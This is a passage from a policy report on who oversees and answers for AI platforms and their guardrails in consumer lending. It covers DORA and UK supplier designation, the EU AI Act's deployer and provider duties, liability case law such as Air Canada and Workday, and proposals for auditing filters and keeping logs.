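Compliance software also seems to be consolidating, and 32% of the supervisors in the EBA's survey already saw a significant risk in reliance on a few compliance products. In FinTech Global's *Is RegTech evolving into infrastructure itself?*, Areg Nzsdejan, who runs the compliance software company Cardamon, says that compliance teams at large institutions manage 15, 20 or sometimes 30 suppliers and are generally moving towards fewer. He expects larger systems to absorb basic monitoring and screening, while specialists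 survive by judging what a rule means for a particular firm. Cardamon sells that kind of specialist work, so he has a commercial interest in this forecast, but it is plausible. It would leave more firms relying on the same systems for basic monitoring and screening.

### Who supervises the suppliers?

Financial regulators used to deal with this risk mainly through the firms they supervised. The EU and Britain now also oversee some of those firms' suppliers directly.

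Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts. Three European authorities, for banking, insurance and markets, used these registers to identify critical suppliers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities considered how important each supplier was to the financial system, whether it supported essential work, and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers could object before the final decision.

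In Britain the Treasury chooses the suppliers, usually on the advice of the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA, which then oversee them jointly. The first four suppliers came under oversight on 13 July 2026, and the Treasury named five more on 17 November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

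| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers designated | 19 | 9 |
| Cloud companies among them | AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, among others | AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle |
| What overseers can do | Demand information, investigate, inspect, make recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose penalties | Require scenario tests, incident reports and self-assessments, and order reviews by outside experts |
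| Anthropic and OpenAI | Not designated | Not designated |

The British duties in the table come from Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Suppliers must report incidents in stages to the affected firms as well as to regulators, which could help a lender whose platform had gone down. Regulators are still working out who will pay for this oversight and are taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

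AI developers may come under EU oversight later. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) gives a similar account. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* notes that a British parliamentary committee asked the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers before the end of 2026. The Treasury has designated the cloud providers but no specialist AI developer.

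Regulators in both places therefore oversee the owners of Bedrock and Foundry, but they may not oversee the platforms' guardrails. The British regime covers only specific services that the financial system depends on, and the Treasury says it does not extend to a supplier's entire operations. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) adds that oversight is limited to the resilience of those services. A regulator with this remit would want to know whether a filter stays available during a power cut, but would have much less reason to test whether it recognises a false answer about missed payments.

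The regimes work best for outages. They might reduce the harm from a withdrawal by making the supplier warn firms early, but they could not have stopped the American government's order. The EU's power over American companies is also uncertain. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control regulators will have over cloud providers, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

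Under both regimes, financial firms must still check their suppliers themselves rather than rely on the overseer. A lender in London or Dublin has to assess its platform, plan for an outage and manage the contract, even while regulators are inspecting the same platform.

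## Who answers when the platform's checks fail?

Suppose the lender operates in Ireland, and a borrower takes out a two-year loan of €5,000 at 13% a year. Ten days later she changes her mind and asks the assistant whether she can cancel. It replies that a loan is binding once the money has reached her account. That is false, because EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most consumer loans. She keeps the loan and pays about €700 in interest. If she had withdrawn, she would have repaid the €5,000 and about €18 in interest.

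The reply passed every filter the lender had switched on. The model's developer, the platform and the lender all played some part in the mistake, but the borrower has a contract only with the lender.

### A bank can outsource the work but not the duty

Financial regulators in the EU already hold firms responsible for services they outsource. Under DORA, the EU law on financial firms' technology, a firm that buys technology services must "remain fully responsible" for obeying DORA and the rest of financial services law. The European Banking Authority took the same position in its 2019 outsourcing guidelines and warned banks against becoming "empty shells" with nobody left who can supervise the suppliers.

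In joint guidance from 2023, the US Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators also told banks that using a third party does not reduce their responsibility to operate safely and obey the law, including consumer protection law. The guidance covers the whole relationship with a supplier, from planning and background checks to the contract, monitoring and termination. It is not binding in itself, but examiners use it when they inspect a bank.

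The Central Bank of Ireland applied the same rule when it fined Coinbase Europe for failures in monitoring that its American sister company had run. If a lender told its regulator "the filter passed the reply", it could expect the regulator to ask how it had determined what the filter could catch.

The rule helps the borrower, who can complain to the company she knows. It seems less effective at getting the filter fixed, because it relies on the lender to supervise the platform, and a lender with a small software team cannot inspect Amazon's or Microsoft's classifiers. DORA requires contracts for critical or important functions to include rights of inspection and audit, which could help. But an assistant that answers questions may not count as critical or important, and DORA does not cover some companies that only lend.

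### Is the assistant high-risk?

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

The lender's assistant is probably not a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat AI that evaluates a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not AI that helps customers understand an application form or handles complaints after a decision. The false answer about cancelling the loan seems closer to customer support than to credit scoring.

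The lender could make its assistant high-risk by adding one feature. The guidelines define a creditworthiness evaluation as an assessment of someone's ability and willingness to pay. If the assistant began using borrowers' income and payment history to decide who gets a payment holiday, it would be doing something very similar. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a law firm's commentary on the guidelines, notes that a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is.

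The lender would then have the duties in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, the official text of the rules for deployers. It would have to follow the system's instructions for use, assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and monitor the system. If it had reason to think the system presented a serious risk even when used as instructed, it would have to stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities. Borrowers would have a right to know that a high-risk system was making or helping to make decisions about them. VDE, a German technology association, points out that a bank that uses AI for credit checks must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.

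These duties are harder to fake than a policy document. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many companies offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would be the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. For the lender, the reviewer could be an employee who can switch off the assistant's answers about cancellation the same afternoon someone reports a wrong one.

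Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The lender controls its Bedrock logs, but if it never turned logging on, it would have nothing to keep. Six months is much longer than the 30 days Anthropic recommends, but a borrower could easily take more than six months to learn that she once had a right to cancel. Financial firms must keep the logs with their other regulatory records, which may be kept for longer.

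Under the Act, a financial firm that complies with banking law's rules on internal governance counts as having met its general duty to monitor the AI. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the quality of the monitoring then depends on examiners who may know far more about lending than about chatbots.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

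| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
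| Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms that the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot kept its original date. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same 2027 and 2028 dates for reporting serious incidents.

Older systems get an exemption that could matter more than the delay. If a private company puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the new duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. A lender could therefore launch a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and remain exempt for years. But platforms often replace models, and it is unclear whether a new model behind the same interface would count as a significant change.

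The AI Act currently does very little for the borrower who wanted to cancel. The assistant's builder has to make sure she knows she is talking to AI, and the lender has to take steps to improve its staff's understanding of AI, though the amendments softened that duty. Neither rule makes the false answer unlawful. Her protection comes from ordinary consumer and credit law, which applies to the lender however it produced the answer.

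### When the lender becomes the provider

The Act calls the company that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name the "provider", and gives it heavier duties than it gives a deployer. A business can be both, and the lender probably is, since it assembled the assistant from other companies' parts and runs it under its own name. Being a provider adds little to the lender's duties as long as the assistant is not high-risk.

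The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system that someone else built. It can put its own name on the system, substantially modify it, or change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Thinking of affixing your logo to an AI system* warns businesses about the first, because a marketing department could do this without asking a lawyer.

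Suppose the lender turns a general-purpose assistant from the platform's owner into a credit scorer. The lender then replaces the owner as the provider of that system. But under the 2026 amendments, the owner must give the lender technical documents, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". The lender could use this requirement to ask for the error rates that are missing from the platforms' manuals. Refusing to cooperate can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

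The owner can avoid its whole obligation to the lender by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Most platform owners would have good reason to include this in their terms.

A platform's terms will not necessarily protect it if its advertising contradicts them. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026), under the draft guidelines it is not enough for a supplier to exclude high-risk uses in its terms if its overall presentation promotes them. DLA Piper (2026) observes that many suppliers of general-purpose AI advertise it for recruitment and public-sector decisions. A platform owner that advertised an assistant for credit scoring but banned credit scoring in its terms might itself be the provider of a high-risk system.

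The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its parts and services, presumably including any guardrail. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. So a lender with a credit scorer can insist on learning how the guardrail works, but the Act doesn't entitle a lender to this for an ordinary assistant, even one that misleads borrowers about their rights.

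### American state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two of the best-known American AI laws, would not affect the lender. They regulate companies that develop the most advanced models and put no duties on businesses that only use them.

The laws written for deployers mostly address discrimination. Curl and Rozenshtein's leading example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and they also list an Illinois law on discriminatory AI in hiring and Californian rules on automated employment systems. As passed, Colorado's law covered lending decisions and put duties on both developers and deployers. When Curl and Rozenshtein wrote in March, lawmakers had postponed it until at least June 2026. Even a strict version would do more for a borrower denied a loan because of her race than for one who got a wrong answer about cancelling.

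General rules against misleading consumers fit the wrong answer better, and two states limit a company's ability to blame the AI. Since 2024, a business that breaks the laws enforced by Utah's consumer protection division has been unable to defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement. California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants in California can still argue that another company was partly at fault, so a lender there could try to blame its platform.

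### What the contract covers

Cloud companies call the division of work with their customers "shared responsibility". *Beyond shared responsibility* (Dave Vellante and Krista Case, SiliconANGLE, 2026) explains that the provider secures the cloud itself, while the customer secures whatever it puts there. Many early customers misunderstood this and assumed that Amazon was protecting their data.

It is easy to make the same mistake with AI guardrails. The platform is responsible for running the filter, but the lender is responsible for choosing its settings and deciding whether it suits the use. AWS has gone further in its terms, making customers responsible for the advice they give and the decisions they make using its AI services, and telling them to check outputs for accuracy.

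The platforms' manuals also help protect platform owners. A customer will struggle to argue that an owner broke its promises when the service failed in a way the manual described, such as letting requests through while the filter was down.

Even a lender with a good claim could recover only part of its loss. Amazon and Microsoft have generally limited their liability under their standard agreements to roughly what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. Suppose the lender pays the platform €50,000 a year, and 400 borrowers who would have cancelled their loans each lose about €690 because of the same false answer. Compensating them would cost €276,000. Under a €50,000 cap, the lender could recover less than a fifth of that, and only if it could show that the platform had broken the contract. A large bank might negotiate a higher cap, but a small lender usually has to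 accept the standard terms.

The indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses from certain lawsuits, deal mainly with a different risk, copyright infringement. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all offered to defend customers against infringement claims over text or images that their AI services produce. Microsoft's offer applies only if customers use the filters and other safeguards it specifies.

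These offers show that a platform's owner will protect customers against failures of its safeguards when it understands the risk. Copyright law is roughly the same for every customer in a country, so the owner can build one filter for all of them. But the owner would have to know each lender's products and local law before it could sensibly offer the same protection for answers about loans.

Vellante and Case argue that dividing responsibility by layer no longer works for agents, because an agent's authority passes through a chain of companies. They would instead ask which company has the power to act, which can halt the agent, which holds the evidence and which bears the cost. The answers for the lender might look like this.

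| Question | Lender | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do what? | Writes the instructions and chooses the tools | Runs the model and updates the filters |
| Who can stop it? | Can switch off the assistant | Can block a reply or suspend the lender |
| Who can prove what happened? | Holds the conversation, if logging was on | Knows which version of the filter was running |
| Who pays? | Compensates the borrower and pays any fine | Owes at most a capped sum, if it broke the contract |

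The third row could cause trouble in a dispute. To show that the platform was at fault, the lender may need records that only the platform has, and a standard contract gives the platform little reason to produce them. The table also doesn't show that nobody is responsible for checking whether the assistant's answers are true, unless the lender has given someone that job.

### An airline's chatbot

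The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It said that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the date on their ticket. But the airline did not give the discount to customers who applied after their trip, as another page on its website explained.

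Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this a remarkable submission. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

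The facts are very close to the borrower's case, but the ruling does not bind other courts, let alone Irish ones. The tribunal also did not have to decide whether a company takes reasonable care by buying a well-known supplier's safety checks. The lender could argue that buying them was reasonable care, since it used the same filters as thousands of other businesses. But a lender that had read the platform's manuals could hardly claim to have relied on the default filters to catch false answers.

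### A supplier in court

*Mobley v. Workday* is about whether a rejected job applicant can hold the software supplier liable instead of the employer. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software for managing staff, in a federal court in California. He claims that its AI screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability when he applied for jobs at companies that use them.

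Workday replied that it was not the employer. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency, because it does not recruit candidates, but accepted that it could be its customers' "agent". Those customers had plausibly handed Workday the traditional employer's job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. According to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI Driven Hiring Tools*, being an agent brings Workday within the definition of "employer" in three federal discrimination laws.

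In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Mobley could then notify people in a similar position and invite them to join. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that appear neutral but disadvantage older people more, and pointed out that two federal appeals courts had agreed.

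Workday next argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. At a hearing, the judge called this position "odd" and noted that it would seem to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. In June 2026 the court ruled that Workday must face the California claims, Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, presents the ruling as a warning to employers as well.

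These rulings let the case continue without finding that Workday discriminated against anyone. They also help the borrower less than they might seem to, because Workday's customers allegedly let its software help decide whom to reject, whereas the lender asked its platform to look for hate, violence and a few other harms. Nobody asked the platform to explain credit law, so it is hard to call it the lender's agent for that task. The argument would be much stronger if the platform sold a ready-made AI loan agent that decided who could have a payment holiday.

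### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim more directly against suppliers. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, even if it was not careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that its product was defective if it refuses. Companies cannot exclude their liability to the injured person by contract.

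Those rules would solve several of the lender's and the borrower's problems if they covered purely financial losses. But the Directive provides compensation only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and lost or corrupted personal data. The borrower has lost only money, nearly €700, so the Directive does not help her.

It could matter a great deal in another case. Suppose a charity runs a support chatbot on a platform, and a faulty update breaks the platform's self-harm filter. A user injured as a result could argue that the filter was a defective component and claim against the platform's owner. The owner might reply that the filter is a service and not part of any product, and courts have yet to settle how the new rules apply to such filters.

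### Who should pay?

Economists who study accident law often recommend putting liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein include this among their factors for designing AI policy, and argue that a rule works better when lawmakers identify more precisely the harm and the party best placed to prevent it.

Who can fix a flaw most cheaply depends on the flaw. Suppose each of 1,000 lenders could stop false answers about cancellation by spending €5,000 on a written rule and some tests. The platform would need to study each lender's loans and the law in each country, which might cost €20,000 per lender, so the lenders should do it. Now suppose the platform's filter misses most abuse in Polish. The platform could retrain it once for €500,000, while substitutes at €40,000 for each of the 1,000 lenders would cost €40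 million. These figures are invented, but differences of this size seem likely, because each lender already knows its own loans, while all the lenders use the same filter.

There are other good reasons to start with the deployer. It chose to put an assistant in front of borrowers, it profits from the loans, and it can correct an account the same day. The borrower also needs somebody to claim against without first finding out which of three companies made the mistake. Curl and Rozenshtein note that rules for companies higher up the chain tend to be blunter. Such rules could lead a platform to block every question about debt.

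The case for moving some liability to the platform rests on what deployers cannot see or change. Williams and colleagues point out that businesses that adapt another company's model may know little about how it was made and can weaken its safeguards without realising it. These businesses may also be unable to repair a fault if they can reach the model only through the supplier's service. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the developer cannot foresee every use either. They expect rules for developers to be necessary, and would add rules for businesses that adapt models only where those businesses can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

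Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. No authority could inspect that many deployers closely. Some deployers could not afford to compensate their customers after a serious failure, but the platforms' owners could. In the game-theoretic model that Laufer and colleagues analysed, a rule that binds only deployers can make the product less safe.

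The EU has already tried dividing liability by control in one area. Its new ban on AI that makes child abuse material or non-consensual intimate images applies to the provider if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The amending regulation lists guardrails and content filters among these safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system to make such material, so a provider's missing safeguards alone don't make the deployer liable under the ban.

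That division works because everyone agrees on what the filter should catch, and the provider can build it without knowing anything about the deployer's business. It could reasonably extend to other failures that only the platform can fix, such as a faulty update or a filter that stops working without triggering an alert. The lender would still compensate the borrower first, then recover the money from the platform. The platform would have to keep the evidence, and the liability cap could not apply to these faults. The lender would remain responsible for the false answer about cancelling a loan, since it could have found the error by asking its own assistant the question.

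## What would make reliance on a platform justified?

If the lender's staff asked their assistant a few hundred questions about loans every month, they would learn something about the platform's checks that the manuals leave out, but not whether an auditor could trust the platform's records or how the lender would cope if the platform went down. The lender needs other safeguards for those risks, some of which only the platform's owner or an authority can provide.

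### Error rates that anyone can read

An independent tester can run a platform's filter on messages that people have already labelled, count the misses and false alarms, and publish both. The results would help the lender most if the tester reported them separately for each kind of harm, language and setting, and stated which version of the filter was tested. Waibl and colleagues tested 24 systems with a team of three, so the work is feasible.

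The test need not be very large. Suppose the tester gives a filter 200 false answers about loans and it catches 106, or 53%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 46% and 60%, which is precise enough to tell this filter from one that catches 90%. False alarms take more examples to measure because a good filter raises so few. If 3,000 harmless messages produce 30 false alarms, the true rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.4%, or about 6,000 to 14,000 false alarms in a million conversations.

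The tester needs little help from the platform to count a filter's mistakes. "Black-box" access, which lets an auditor send queries and observe the answers, is usually enough, and every paying customer already has it. Langenbucher describes a debate about whether auditors of AI need "white-box" access, which also lets them examine the model's weights and training data. Some researchers consider black-box access too little for the most advanced models, because some safety problems don't show in the answers.

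Most of the cost comes from writing and labelling the examples. If this work cost €300,000 a year (an invented figure), a small lender could not afford it alone, but 1,000 lenders could share it for €300 each through a trade association. The platform's owner could also pay, as long as it did not choose the examples.

Published tests can mislead because engineers who have seen the examples can train a filter to pass them, so the tester has to keep some examples secret and replace them regularly. A platform's automatic updates can also make a test result out of date without anyone at the lender noticing. There is little evidence on whether publishing error rates makes filters better. Langenbucher notes that AI auditors rarely publish their results or methods, but cites a 2022 survey in which people asked to name the best auditors tended to name ones that do.

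### Who should check the platform?

A platform could also submit to regular checks by an accredited body, meaning one that a public authority has approved and continues to supervise. Langenbucher divides the organisations that check AI for legal compliance into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Why it might be strict | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established firms | Auditors and law firms | They have a reputation to lose | They may sell consulting to the same clients |
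| New specialists | ORCAA, Credo AI, BABL AI | They need to build a reputation | They may win business by pleasing clients |
| Publicly accredited bodies | The EU AI Act's "notified bodies" | An authority supervises them and can withdraw its approval | They answer a narrow question about one product |

A bank that uses an AI model for credit decisions could, for instance, ask its usual auditor to test the model for discrimination, or ask an accredited body to assess the model against the AI Act and issue a certificate.

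Some scholars of finance want such gatekeepers to face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they were careful. Courts would not have to decide what counted as reasonable care, and injured outsiders could sue without a contract. Langenbucher argues against extending this to AI. Financial auditors work with fairly settled terms, whereas AI researchers still disagree about what "fairness" and "explainability" mean. A checker could lose a lawsuit over a standard that was unsettled when it did the work, which would make insurance expensive. It also usually sees only part of the system, so another party might have been able to prevent the harm at lower cost. The public may also read a certificate on one narrow point as approval of the whole product. To protect itself from liability, a checker would probably recommend more controls than the risk justifies.

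These objections are convincing when the checker has to judge something as broad as whether a credit model is fair, but they are weaker when the checker reports a measurement. "This filter caught 106 of these 200 false answers" has a clear meaning, and anyone with the examples can repeat the test. A tester who carelessly got such a measurement wrong could reasonably be liable under ordinary negligence rules.

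Langenbucher proposes two layers of disclosure instead of strict liability. Checkers would publish their methods and standards in general terms, and each company they assessed would get a short certificate or score. The details of how a company meets the requirements would stay private. Lawmakers and rival checkers could then learn from each other's methods, and AI companies could see what to expect while still designing a product. Langenbucher accepts that checkers would give away methods they had paid to develop and that the industry might settle on a poor method too early.

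The lender would need a separate score for each kind of harm, because an overall figure like the one for Azure's filter doesn't show how much the filter's accuracy varies between them. These scores would still fit on a page.

Langenbucher's other proposal is for governance rules covering both the checker itself and its dealings with the client. The rules for the checker would follow those for notified bodies, which must be independent of the companies they assess, employ competent staff and avoid consulting work that could affect their judgement. New York City's law on AI in hiring also requires an independent auditor, with no financial interest in the employer or the software's seller, but it doesn't require the auditor to have a licence or qualification.

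A client could model its oversight on the audit committee, a group of directors to whom auditors can report a problem without going through the executives responsible for it. A committee for AI would also need people who can explain code to lawyers and law to programmers. Langenbucher concedes that it is hard to find directors who are both independent and knowledgeable about AI. A small lender is unlikely to have such a committee, but it could send the test results straight to a director who did not choose the platform.

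### The breast implants that passed inspection

Accreditation has failed badly before. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants from industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, was the notified body that assessed the manufacturer for its European safety marking. A woman who sued TÜV argued that it had made no unannounced inspections and would have discovered the fraud if it had checked the manufacturer's delivery notes and invoices.

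According to Langenbucher, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. The court left liability to national law. German judges decided that TÜV, a notified body, had done its job, while French courts found it negligent for the same conduct. EU rules now require unannounced visits for medical devices.

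A body that certified a guardrail by reading Amazon's or Microsoft's documents could make the same mistake. It would learn only that a filter existed and what its owner intended it to do. But surprise inspections are much easier for software than for a factory. An inspector could open an ordinary customer account and send test messages without the platform's owner knowing which customer was the inspector.

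It also matters who chooses and pays the checker. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

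A credit authority could copy most of this by charging platforms a fee, assigning the tester itself and repeating a few of the tests. The effect might be smaller for AI, because misleading replies are harder to measure than chimney smoke. Still, this evidence is much better than the evidence for most AI auditing proposals.

### Paying a private regulator

*Regulatory Markets*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, goes further by proposing private regulators. A government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses firms that can show they achieve them. Companies must buy regulation from one of these firms, but they can choose which one and switch later. The regulators compete on cost and convenience. The government measures their results and can suspend or revoke their licences, which is meant to stop them from competing on leniency.

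Suppose a credit authority decided that AI assistants should give no more than two wrong answers about borrowers' rights in every 1,000. A private regulator might sample a lender's conversations automatically, test its assistant with trick questions, or require a particular filter. The authority would let the regulator choose its method, then take its own sample across all the lenders that had hired that regulator and count the errors.

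That sample would have to be fairly large. In 1,000 answers, the authority would expect to find about two errors if the private regulator is meeting the target and about five if the true error rate is two and a half times the target. Chance could easily hide that difference. In 10,000 answers, the authority would expect to find about 20 or 50, which are hard to confuse.

Langenbucher mainly wants to control who may check AI and how they work, while Hadfield and Clark want to measure what happens to the public afterwards. Measuring outcomes would make box-ticking harder, since a private regulator with good paperwork would still lose its licence if borrowers kept getting wrong answers. This approach suits the lender's problem because someone can check whether an answer about a loan was right, but it works badly for rare disasters because the authority could see years of perfect results before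 the first one.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge several ways the scheme could fail. A private regulator might help its customers cheat in order to keep them. Competition might never develop if there are only two or three companies to regulate, or if switching regulators is expensive. The government might neglect its part. They cite the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the Boeing 737 MAX, a passenger jet that crashed twice after what they call grossly underfunded oversight by the American aviation authority. Companies' fees would cover some of the cost of regulation, but the government would still have to pay people to check the results.

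A platform's owner would be a poor candidate for a licence. Microsoft would be judging replies from a service it sells, and the lender could not change its regulator without changing its platform. An independent firm that read logs from several platforms would fit the scheme better. Clark and Hadfield also have an interest in the proposal, since Clark's company would be regulated under it and Hadfield was advising OpenAI when the paper appeared. They argue for the scheme from theory and past failures, and report no trial of it.

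### What the new audits will cover

Auditors will soon examine some of the biggest AI companies, but mostly for something other than the quality of the filters that deployers buy.

| Arrangement | Whom it covers | What someone checks | Does it reach the platform's filters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law, audits from 2028 | Developers of the most advanced models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Whether the developer follows its own plan for catastrophic risks and publishes the required reports | Only if a filter is part of that plan |
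| White House accord, auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Model safety and internal controls | The published deadlines do not mention them |
| Notified bodies under the AI Act | Providers of some high-risk systems | The system's documentation and the provider's quality management | Not for an ordinary assistant like the lender's |
| ISO 42001 certificate | Any organisation that applies | How the organisation manages AI | It covers the management around a filter, not the error rate |

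The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has fairly strong rules on auditor independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that similar laws in California and New York do not require such audits.

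The audit covers a much narrower subject, catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon. An auditor might examine a developer's safeguards against helping someone build such a weapon, and those safeguards would protect the lender's borrowers along with everyone else. But no auditor would look for wrong answers about loans. The developer also writes the plan it is audited against, so a developer that promised little could pass easily.

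The White House accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026) describes the December meeting between officials and the six signatories about the deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. This resembles Langenbucher's idea for the client's side, but the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

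The accord also leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, which own Bedrock and Foundry. Both attended the signing but did not sign, Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Google signed and owns a platform, so its auditor could in principle examine its filters too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, alleges that the deal has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements.

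Certificates apply more directly to the platforms. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for oversight and how it assesses risks. AWS announced in 2024 that it had obtained a certificate covering Bedrock, and in 2025 Microsoft announced one covering models on Foundry. A certificate is some evidence that the company has assigned responsibilities and written them down. But a company could meet the standard in full and still offer a filter that misses half of the false answers about loans.

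SOC 2, an older American standard that accountants developed for cloud services, results in an auditor's report on a company's controls rather than a certificate. The lender should check which services and controls the report covers before relying on it.

### Records that the lender cannot lose

Keeping logs costs very little. A million conversations at 10 kilobytes each take up 10 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a year to store at ordinary cloud prices. Protecting borrowers' private messages and having someone read them cost more.

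A complete log lets the lender repair past mistakes. Coinbase Europe could rescreen 30 million transactions because it still had the records, and a lender that discovered a fault in its filter could likewise rerun old conversations. The lender could also copy Metro Bank's daily count by having its software compare the number of replies sent with the number of filter results received each night. If Foundry's filter had been down and let replies through, the totals would differ, and someone would know the next morning.

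An authority needs evidence that does not depend on the lender. The platform could keep a record of every check, with the time, the filter's version, the setting and the result, but none of the borrower's words. These records would show whether the lender had turned a filter down and whether the platform had changed the filter. They would not show whether a reply was true, so an investigator would still need the lender's copy of the conversation.

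Platform owners might object that detailed records reveal trade secrets. Langenbucher describes a similar conflict over automated decisions in a 2025 case before the EU's Court of Justice, involving the credit information company Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that a person must get enough information to understand and contest a decision, but that trade secrets can justify withholding the algorithm itself. Illinois's approach could work for authorities and auditors, who would see everything under strict confidentiality. But if they cannot take notes, they may find it hard to defend their conclusions later.

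### Someone who can read the results

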